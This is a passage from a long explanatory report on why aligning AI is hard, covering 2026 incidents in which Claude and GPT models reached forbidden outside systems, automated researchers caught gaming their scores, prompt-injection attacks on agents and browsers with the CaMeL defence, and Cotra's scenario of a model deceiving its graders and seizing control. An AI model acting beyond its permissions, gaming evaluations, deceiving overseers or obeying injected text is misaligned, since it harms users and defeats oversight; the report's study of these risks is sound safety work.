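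The form reading has the best direct evidence, because Anthropic's experiment with flawed environments changed the training while keeping the starting model the same. However, the experiment compared careful RL with careless RL, rather than comparing RL with a different way of building an equally capable system, such as one that doesn't act as an agent.

Anthropic's later investigation of four incidents, in which Claude models gained access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, complicates the case that the form of training is responsible. One fault it identified was biased reasoning, a tendency to explain away signs that the systems were real. The company found no single cause. Biased reasoning did not become more common during RL runs, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. But adding environments designed to teach alignment reduced it, so the content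 of the training still mattered.

Persistence gives the level reading some support, because only a capable agent can keep working on a barrier until it finds a weakness. But if capability alone determined the difficulty, newer and stronger models should be steadily worse, and on some tests they are better. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of runs, while the more capable Astra never did. In a simulation of one of the Claude incidents, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

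Both companies tested their own models after incidents had shown them what to correct, so the results are weak evidence about failures they haven't seen yet. A 30% rate is also still high. Overall, the evidence favours form as an explanation of why these agents misbehave. Their level of capability determines how much damage they can do, and order matters mainly because the checks came late.

### Automated alignment researchers

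AI itself may make alignment work easier. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results. Each method got about half an hour of training on one processor.

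The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap to perfect performance that it closed. A model that improved from 60% to 90% on a benchmark would have closed 30 of the 40 missing points, or 75% of the gap. They combined the scores from several benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 75% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third would score zero. This made it harder to do well by fixing only one symptom.

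The agents succeeded on all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers had made proposals. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

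In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 produced roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap. The company's full alignment training closed 72% in the released Opus 4.8.

These results count against the idea that alignment is always slow and expensive. In the two-step model, they lower the cost C of reaching a given standard without changing the design. Their main limitation is that nobody tested whether the improvements last through long RL on other tasks, which is when agents learn to cheat.

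The methods may also have had a larger alignment tax than the headline result suggests. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could detect drops in instruction-following scores only if they exceeded about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods lowered these scores for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

Both the agents and the researchers also need a benchmark to aim at. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to appear only in agents that work for days, where each experiment is slow. They worry that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. This version of the order problem would remain even if companies spent generously on alignment. A monitor also caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by retraining the same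 model in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result.

### What the 2026 pauses were meant to fix

After the incidents of July 2026, both companies stopped some training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in RL on its latest models intended for release. The company used the time to better isolate its research systems, test them for weaknesses and extend its monitoring. It held back its largest planned run for longer, partly to gather more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, and restarted it on 28 August.

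Nolan (2026), in Fortune, wrote that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic says it paused only the higher-risk RL environments for those models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company did so to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems in which the models work. Most of the RL had resumed by the end of August, though some environments were still awaiting human review.

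Most of this work made misbehaving agents easier to contain. It did less to change what agents learn, though OpenAI also extended its alignment training to more stages of its RL runs. Anthropic's freeze in April, three months before it disclosed any incident, addressed the source of the difficulty more directly.

The pauses show that developers will accept some expense and delay. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, and had stopped work on most new features. But both companies resumed most of their training of agents by reward within weeks.

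The summer's pauses also came only after serious incidents or evidence of dangerous capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but withdrew the promise in February. A company that pauses alone loses time to its rivals, while the safety benefits go partly to everyone else. Anthropic now says the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the industry's pace. Such coordination would share the burden of slowing down among competitors, much as the Core Infrastructure Initiative shared the cost of maintaining OpenSSL.

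## AI agents that read untrusted text

The agents in the last section misbehaved because of what their training had rewarded. Even if nothing went wrong in training, an agent can do harm because an outsider tells it to. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarize her email, and one message might contain an order to forward her tax documents to a stranger. If the assistant obeys, that order is a prompt injection, which is text placed in a document or web page that an AI system obeys as if its user had written it.

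### One stream of text

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. When an agent opens a web page, its software adds the page's text to the sequence that already contains the user's request. Developers can mark where the page begins and ends and train the model to give the marked text less authority. But the marks are also text, and the training makes the model more likely to treat the page this way without guaranteeing that it will.

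Websites once had a similar problem with databases. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL, and many websites built each command by pasting in a visitor's words. A visitor who typed a piece of SQL instead of a name could add their own command. Parameterised queries fix this by sending the database the command first, with blanks for the visitor's words. The database interprets the command before it fills in the blanks, so nothing in them can become a command.

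The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it is dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued in December 2025 that parameterised queries work because a database handles instructions and data differently, whereas a language model has only the "next token". He says filters, special training and marking the data are all attempts to impose that distinction on a technology that lacks it. He therefore expects that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and that developers who assume otherwise will protect their systems badly.

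He would treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant that someone without authority can persuade to misuse its own. The sensible response is to limit the model's authority. He also warned that attacks on SQL peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites, and that better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. AI agents may follow the same pattern.

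### Products before a solution

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, wrote in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) that he really wanted an assistant with access to his private data and tools, and that everyone else did too. He also called prompt injection an enormous roadblock to deploying one safely.

Companies released such agents anyway. In June 2025 a serious flaw came to light in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. An email could carry hidden instructions that took effect when the user asked for a summary of her inbox, according to IlSoftware.it's *Browser AI sotto attacco*. In October OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with an agent that could click and type on the user's behalf. Within hours, people showed that a few words in a Google Doc could influence it, according to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable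 prompt attacks*.

OpenAI knew that prompt injection was a risk. In the week Atlas launched, Fortune (2025) described two of OpenAI's safeguards: a mode in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts, and another that requires the user to watch while the agent acts on sensitive sites. Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described prompt injection, like scams that target people, as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

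By then OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack Atlas, and was training Atlas's agent to resist the attacks that model found. In one attack, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive. OpenAI advised people to keep the agent logged out where possible, to check what it asked them to confirm, and to avoid broad requests such as telling it to deal with their email however it saw fit. This advice is reasonable, but customers who follow it give up some of the convenience they wanted from the agent.

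OpenAI has since dropped Atlas and plans to close it on 9 August 2026, though apparently not because of its security. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* reports that the company had found it hard to get people to change browsers. OpenAI moved the agent's features to the ChatGPT app and a Chrome extension.

### How often attacks succeed

The most recent measurements come from Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, banking, messaging and travel booking, so that several agents share each task. The benchmark contains 97 ordinary tasks. They also ran each model 949 times with hostile text planted in the data. The models in the table had no protection beyond their own training.

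| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% |

Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two models from 2026, did far better than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. (Flash Lite's low rate probably reflects incompetence, since a model also needs some skill to carry out an attacker's instructions.) But the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and a real attacker can change his approach when one fails. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's rate of zero doesn't show general resistance, and cite a large public competition in which adaptive attackers had some success against every frontier model tested.

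Even a low success rate matters when an attacker can easily target many agents. If 10,000 people's agents read the same hostile email and 1.5% follow its instructions, the attacker controls 150 of them. Zero successes in 949 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%, which would give the attacker 40 agents. Willison (2025) made the same point in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calling a 99% detection rate a failing grade in security.

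Tests of real products are less precise but more worrying. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* describes how researchers from the security company Zenity attacked five AI browsers and extensions in August 2026 and found flaws in all five. Anthropic's Claude extension sent phishing emails without the user's knowledge. A calendar invitation let the researchers take over a whole PC through Perplexity's Comet, because Comet could read and write files. Perplexity has fixed that flaw, but only Google fixed everything the researchers reported.

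### Fixing the plan first

In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL, a design that assumes the model will sometimes be fooled. Willison's example is a request to find Bob's address in the user's latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder there.
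2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the email without showing it to the planning model.
3. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as coming from the email, and anything derived from the address gets the same label.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the address and its label against a policy. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask her first.

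An email that says to delete her files has no effect, because the program contains no step that deletes files and the model reading the email can't add one. An email could still make that model return the attacker's address, which the last two steps are meant to catch. Willison's 2023 design separated the two models but lacked the labels.

CaMeL protects an agent's actions roughly as a parameterised query protects a database, by fixing the instructions before the untrusted text arrives. It works outside the model, and David C is right that nobody has found such a fix inside the model. He recommends safeguards of this kind and cites CaMeL as one of the first major publications on them.

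When Peters-Gill and colleagues protected each agent with CaMeL, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1, from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and to zero for the other three models. All the remaining successes happened when one agent copied text from an untrusted source into its instructions to another agent, which treated those instructions as its user's words. Passing such text through a separate channel stopped these attacks too.

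### What the protection costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarizes CaMeL's original evaluation on AgentDojo as stopping nearly all attacks with "comparable task performance". Builders of rival defences got much worse results when they ran CaMeL. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. In *AgentSys* (2026), which used the small, older model GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL completed about 30% of ordinary tasks and used more than twice as many tokens as two other defences.

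These rivals benefit if CaMeL looks bad, and a low score may partly reflect a weak model, since Flash Lite completes only 23% of AgentDojo's tasks without a defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues made the more useful comparison by running the same models with and without CaMeL, though their team includes one of CaMeL's designers. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks from another benchmark, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On their version of AgentDojo, the strongest models also lost less than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

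Those tests left out part of the protection because they used the fixed plan without any policies. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed. With its own checks on, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without checks, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Much of the drop in completed tasks may therefore come from how CaMeL implements the idea.

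Most of the failures Peters-Gill and colleagues examined arose because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected problem can add a step, while a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches in its program. It also needs each tool's output format in advance. Ordinary agents can work this out as they go, so the benchmarks' tool descriptions didn't include it, and the researchers had to add it. They considered this a modest, one-time job, which makes it a much smaller obstacle to switching than replacing a network's old scanners.

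Planning ahead is harder for an agent that works from a screen, because a page may unexpectedly open with a cookie notice or a login form. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for these cases in advance. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four on AgentDojo, and the agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

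Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and a user who gets constant requests for approval may start approving everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, said he has trouble thinking through such policies himself.

### What remains exposed

CaMeL controls what an agent does but doesn't guarantee that what the agent reads is true. A hostile page can still corrupt a summary or influence which branch of a plan the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could lead their agent to click through to an attacker's site. A policy can't easily prevent this, because a click at a given point on the screen might log in, delete a file or follow a link.

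CaMeL's labels can also be incomplete. Garby and colleagues found that when a secret causes the program to leave a variable unchanged, CaMeL doesn't label that variable, even though its value then reveals something about the secret. The labels don't cover files that users upload either, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes labelling these before companies rely on the design.

As of October 2026, no widely used browsing or email agent appears to have adopted the whole design. OpenAI says it protects Atlas by training the model to resist attacks, monitoring it and asking users to confirm important actions. Fox News reports that Google and Anthropic have also argued for architectural controls, so parts of the design may be in use.

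### How much of the problem was a choice

Prompt injection does damage when a model follows instructions in hostile text and has permission to do something harmful. Suppose 1,000 agents each read one hostile email, 15 follow its instructions, and each of those 15 can send $2,000 (the dollar amounts are invented), for a total loss of $30,000. A model that follows such instructions half as often would save $15,000, while a $100 limit on payments would save $28,500. Because the two factors multiply, the loss can't be divided definitively between them, but a developer can change the permissions immediately.

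The part of the problem that comes from the model looks intrinsic for now. No known language model combines similar abilities with a firm boundary between instructions and data. OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams suggests that any assistant, human or AI, that can understand a stranger's message can be misled by it to some extent.

Agents have wide permissions mostly because developers choose to grant them. Zenity's researchers got Comet's agent to tamper with local files but couldn't get Chrome's to do the same. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a University of Washington study of seven agentic browsers. Browsers have stopped websites from reading each other's data since 1995, but in four of the seven, hostile text on one page could make the agent read data from other sites for the attacker. Adding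 another permission, like adding another function to Log4j, takes a developer almost no effort, and it makes the product more useful to every customer who isn't attacked.

The result of the known-alternative test depends on the task. Willison published his design two and a half years before Atlas, and CaMeL appeared about six months before it. Either was a real alternative for sending Bob a reminder, but neither can do everything an open-ended agent does. If a user tells her agent to carry out whatever her manager's email asks, she wants it to follow the instructions in the email, and a plan made before the agent reads the email can't list them. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who openly accept this limit. Their designs deliberately stop agents from doing arbitrary tasks.

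The payoff test gives a fairly clear result because OpenAI openly traded security for usefulness, though it didn't mention revenue. It advertised agent mode as one of its most general-purpose features and acknowledged that the same generality widens the risk. Buyers also can't easily tell which agent is safer, as with other software.

CaMeL provides an unusually clean reversal test, because the same models became much harder to hijack once it surrounded them. But GPT-5.5 resisted the same attacks without any change in design, so design isn't the only thing that matters. Stronger models also lose less performance when they plan ahead, so CaMeL would probably have reduced performance more in 2023 than it does now. That gives some support to the order reading, since part of the difficulty came from releasing these agents before the safer design was practical for most of their work.

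## AI designs that put safety before capability

CaMeL let researchers test the same models with and without a safer design around them. Nobody can yet make that comparison for the training of a general-purpose AI system, because the designs that put safety first are still mostly proposals. The claim that capability-first development makes alignment harder may therefore fail the known-alternative test.

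### The easiest path

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, considers where that path might lead. She used "transformative AI" to mean AI that could set off an explosion in science and technology. She thought the most straightforward way to build it was to train a large neural network by reinforcement learning on a wide range of hard tasks, scored by people or by automatic measures. Companies already used all these techniques, so they would mainly need more tasks, data and computing power.

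She argued that this would more likely than not end in an AI takeover if three assumptions held.

1. Companies race to train the most powerful models they can, and don't pause before the models could defeat humanity.
2. The training method keeps working at larger scale, up to models that can advance science by themselves.
3. Companies work hard on everyday misbehaviour but take only basic, obvious precautions against a takeover.

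Such a model would understand that it was in training and know a good deal about the people scoring it. Because those people make mistakes, it would score highest by behaving well in general and deceiving them when that scored better. Ordinary safety tests wouldn't reveal this, because the model would know what the testers wanted to see. Later, many copies would do research in the outside world, faster than anyone could follow. Taking control of the scoring might then bring more reward than continuing to please people, and punishing a failed attempt might only teach the model to wait for a better chance.

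The first assumption is mostly about competition, though Cotra thought a government might race too. The second is technical, but the training method matters to the argument because it is the easiest for companies to adopt. The third is partly commercial. Basic precautions deal with the faults that stop a product from selling, such as making prejudiced remarks or deleting a customer's code, so a company can solve its business problem without reducing the risk of takeover.

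Cotra chose the first and third assumptions as a starting point for discussion, without claiming they were true. The third may already be too pessimistic, since Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training in 2026. But people could reasonably disagree about whether the companies' precautions go beyond the basic ones.

Cotra also mentioned training methods that might be safer. Developers could give feedback on a model's internal computation instead of its behaviour, or use AI assistants to help human supervisors keep up with the model. Nobody had trained a leading model with either method, and she saw no strong evidence that using AI assistants this way could be made reliable. The known-alternative test requires more than known ideas, so these methods don't meet it.

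### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, proposed a more radical change with Cohen and other colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The paper traces the worst dangers to agency, the ability to act on the world in pursuit of goals, and describes a system without it, called Scientist AI. One part of the system, a world model, would generate theories to explain data. The other part would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could use Scientist AI to speed up research, or to check the actions an ordinary agent proposes and block the dangerous ones.

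*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) works out the design in more detail. It begins by rewriting the training data. If a company's press release says that its drug works, the rewritten data records only that the company made this claim on a certain date. Whether the drug works becomes a separate unknown fact, and the system has to estimate its probability from all the evidence. Scientist AI is supposed to learn why somebody would write the next sentence of the press release, whereas an ordinary language model learns to write that sentence.

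Developers then train a Predictor to estimate these probabilities. It can answer a question directly, or work through possible explanations generated by a second component, the Explainer. In an invented example, the question is whether a patient's fever will be gone tomorrow, and the Explainer generates two explanations for the fever, a bacterial infection and a viral one. The Predictor gives the bacterial infection a 70% chance, with an 80% chance that the fever will be gone in that case, and the viral infection a 30% chance, with a 30% chance that the fever will be gone. The indirect answer is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65%. If the direct answer is 80%, at least one of the estimates is wrong, and training penalizes the mismatch. Current language models get no such training. According to *Latent Coherence* (2026), earlier work found that their probabilities break even simpler rules, such as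 the rule that the chance of two events both happening can't exceed the chance of either one.

The safety of the design depends mainly on consequence invariance, the requirement that training never reward the Predictor for what happens after people read its answers. Training on thumbs-up ratings would break this rule, and so would picking the version of the Predictor that did best after release.

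Finally, a guardrail withholds any answer that would raise the odds of harm too far above what they would be if the system did not answer. If answering would raise the risk from 0.1% to 1%, the odds would go up about tenfold, so a system with a fivefold limit would withhold the answer.

Bengio and colleagues argue that this training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause a serious disaster, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger consistently across many questions. Few Predictors would do that by chance, and training doesn't reward it. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability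 would be at most one in a million.

Multiplying R by C is easy, but nobody has measured either for a real system, and the reasons for thinking they are small are plausibility arguments. The case for a small C seems weaker, because a system might acquire goals as a by-product of learning to predict well, without anyone rewarding it for having them. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a system would still need a coordinated pattern of wrong answers to do serious harm, and that training penalizes wrong answers. Their guarantee also does not cover misuse, honest mistakes, prompt injection or agents built on top of the Predictor. Rewriting the data may be the hardest engineering problem in the design, and they give only requirements for it, not a finished method.

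Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to build the system. It had 15 employees and $30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). (Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives $40 million, probably the same sum in Canadian dollars.) In September 2026 LawZero received C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, as BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports. Canada is providing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

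LawZero apparently hadn't trained a complete Scientist AI by late 2026. When Nvidia donated computing resources that July, LawZero (2026) said it would use them to train and evaluate "core components". Its list of research includes the design, the safety argument and an experiment on existing models. LawZero found that models from three families could identify where researchers had disturbed their internal signals, often without error. The experiment doesn't test whether a Predictor trained in the proposed way would be honest.

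### Proof instead of testing

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is a response to a weakness of testing, which can find dangerous behaviour but can't show that none remains. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its precautions within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to be able to argue for safety as engineers do. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory eventually reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

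A guaranteed safe system adds three parts to an AI. A world model describes mathematically what would happen if the AI took a given action. A safety specification describes which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or sets an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. The AI can be as hard to understand as any current model, because its outputs take effect only if they pass the verifier.

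Suppose an AI system designs DNA sequences for a laboratory. The specification rules out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. Before the laboratory's machine makes a sequence, the verifier has to show that the risk is below an agreed limit.

Each part can be more or less ambitious. The table gives three of the levels that Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish for each.

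| Part | Weak version | Strong version | Most ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully checked | Rules that must hold in every possible world, so no model is needed |
| Safety specification | The intuitions of human judges | Hand-written rules for a comprehensive set of safety properties | Everything people might want, in every situation |
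| Verifier | Informal testing | A proven limit on the chance of failure | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Engineers already write world models and specifications for narrow jobs, such as controlling an aircraft. Writing them for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice would be much harder, because whether advice does harm depends on a great many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

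A proof also doesn't apply to cases that the world model gets wrong. If the model has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a perfect proof covering 100 steps guarantees only about a 90% chance of safety. Over 1,000 steps, this falls to 37%. Shorter tasks and frequent checks therefore help.

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme with a similar approach. Results so far address only parts of the problem. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites learned world models whose errors researchers can measure, and training methods that guarantee safe improvements. But it presents verifiable world models as a vision for the next generation of agents, and no general-purpose system appears to have such a guarantee.

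One example in the 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues was using AI to translate programs into languages such as Rust, with a proof that the new version did the same job. The market can adopt translations without waiting for such a proof. Sumner's 2026 translation of Bun relied on existing tests instead, and it was in use within weeks.

### Why developers might pass them over

Whether a safer design can survive in the market depends on what developers compete on. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes performance (how well a system does the job), cost (how much it takes to build and run) and date (how soon it is ready). In one scenario, an AI system starts improving so fast that the first company to build one gains control of the future. A rival system that is twice as capable and half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build, loses. In another scenario,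 AI systems take over the economy over several decades, so a 100-day delay hardly matters, but differences in cost and performance matter a lot.

The biggest weakness of both safer designs is how long they will take to be ready. Companies already sell AI agents, while LawZero is still working on components, and a general-purpose guarantee is probably further off. Digital had the same problem with timing when it developed its security kernel.

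Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made the main performance argument against Scientist AI before it was proposed. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), he argued that AI that only advises people will lose out to AI that acts. His first reason was economic. Having a person read and approve every recommendation slows the system down, so competitors will remove that step. His second reason was that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time, so it may become better than a passive system even at answering questions.

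AI companies have since moved from chatbots to agents, much as Gwern predicted. Bengio and colleagues dispute his second reason, at least for science, because they think developers can use a Predictor's probabilities to design good experiments without training an agent. Ordinary code could then choose and run the experiments. But a system that does this is acting on the world, and their safety argument doesn't cover agents built around the Predictor, so developers lose more of the safety guarantee as they do more to match an agent's performance.

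LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is true, customers pay for more than accuracy. Someone who wants her email answered won't be satisfied with an accurate probability that a given reply would please her boss.

Cost may be less of an obstacle. Developers who used Scientist AI as a guardrail would pay for both it and the agent it checks, but OpenAI already accepts extra computing costs for monitoring. Guaranteed safe AI might even become cheaper than testing. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that developers have to repeat thorough tests for every new model, but could reuse a good specification and proof tools.

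Suppose, hypothetically, that testing costs $10 million per model, while proof costs $200 million to set up and then $2 million per model. Proof becomes cheaper overall from the 26th model. But if rivals could reuse the first company's work for free, the free-rider problem would return.

The profit motive therefore easily explains why a developer would pass over either design, but it is much harder to show that either was a real option. A company that wanted to sell a general-purpose agent in 2025 could not have bought or copied either one. It could have helped develop one. As with Rust, a working version might have arrived sooner if the industry had spent more on the research. LawZero's new public funding will be a fairly good test of whether lack of money was the obstacle.

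### Does the difficulty only move?

Critics doubt that a different design would remove the problem. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that reward models and written principles only move the alignment problem into the specification. A formal specification has the same weakness, because a verifier will enforce any mistake in it. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) considers it impossible to specify an objective completely and correctly. He would ask instead whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what tradeoffs.

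Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that a convenient measure of harm may work well in normal conditions and fail once a capable system optimizes for it. But they reply that most other approaches also need a specification, and that outsiders can inspect and dispute a written one.

A similar objection applies to world models. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a literature review, concluded that accurate predictions don't show that a world model is safe to rely on. Errors in its observations, memory or planning can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates.

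Scientist AI may be hard to make honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest answer as the one to which a system assigns the highest probability, which may not be the true one. Suppose a system's calculations suggest that a drug works, but it says the drug doesn't work because it has learned that its graders believe that. If the graders are right, training for truth rewards a dishonest answer. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by making the system's stated reasons contribute to its predictions, but they admit that it could still have beliefs it can't put into words.

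Moving a difficulty can still reduce it. After the seL4 proof, engineers had to trust a short list of assumptions about hardware instead of thousands of lines of code that might contain bugs. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays it well, so checking the program's moves against the rules is easier than understanding the program. However, nobody has an equivalent set of rules for the world economy or human biology, and a system that acts in those domains needs a model of them.

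Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the problem is far beyond anyone's present ability to solve. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training and don't understand the result. They expect that a superintelligence, an AI better than people at almost every mental task, would kill everyone if it were built with methods remotely like today's. If they are right, the choice among current training methods makes little difference, and most of the difficulty of making a superintelligence safe is intrinsic. In a 2026 statement that Großmann quotes, the institute says it wants AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved".

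This is close to the level reading, but it includes some of the order reading because it implies that people could eventually learn enough to proceed. If so, it matters a great deal how long they get to study nearly human-level systems. One reader of *The problem*, a summary of the institute's case, guessed that three years of such work would make a takeover look "3x less likely". People who take the risk seriously can therefore disagree about how fixed the difficulty is.

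Capability-first development may also have made alignment easier. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, recalled that the path to general AI had once seemed to be training agents from scratch to win games. Such agents would have known little about human values, so developers would have had to teach them what people want as well as train them to act on it. A language model learns much of this from human text before alignment training, which may help explain why InstructGPT needed so little extra computation.

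If Leike was right, language models were easier to align than the design researchers had expected, although companies didn't choose them for that reason. But a model can know what people want without pursuing it. Developers have since added long reinforcement learning to language models, making them more like the game-playing agents that worried him. Bengio and colleagues also see a danger in training on human text, because a model that learns to imitate people may imitate their drive for self-preservation.

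### A race in which safety gets more expensive

Competition can make teams neglect safety even though a disaster would hurt them too. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows how, using a model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses only its level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s.

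Everything else is fixed. There are n teams, and each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity, so when e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anybody's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose 0.5 and five choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. A wider range of skill makes the race safer, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins. Information can make the race more dangerous. If each of the two teams learns its own skill, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%, partly because a team that knows it is weak gives up safety to stay in the race.

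In this model, each unit of safety also takes a fixed one unit of skill. If capability-first choices make later systems harder to align, each unit of safety takes more skill, say p units. The same calculation then gives s = μ/(pne).

Suppose two teams, again with μ and e at 1, take shortcuts now that double how far each unit of safety sets them back in a later race. In that race they choose a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.5, which raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 75%. If an agreement halves their enmity before the race, they choose a safety level of 0.5, which still leaves a 50% risk. Without the earlier shortcuts, the same agreement would have led both teams to choose full safety.

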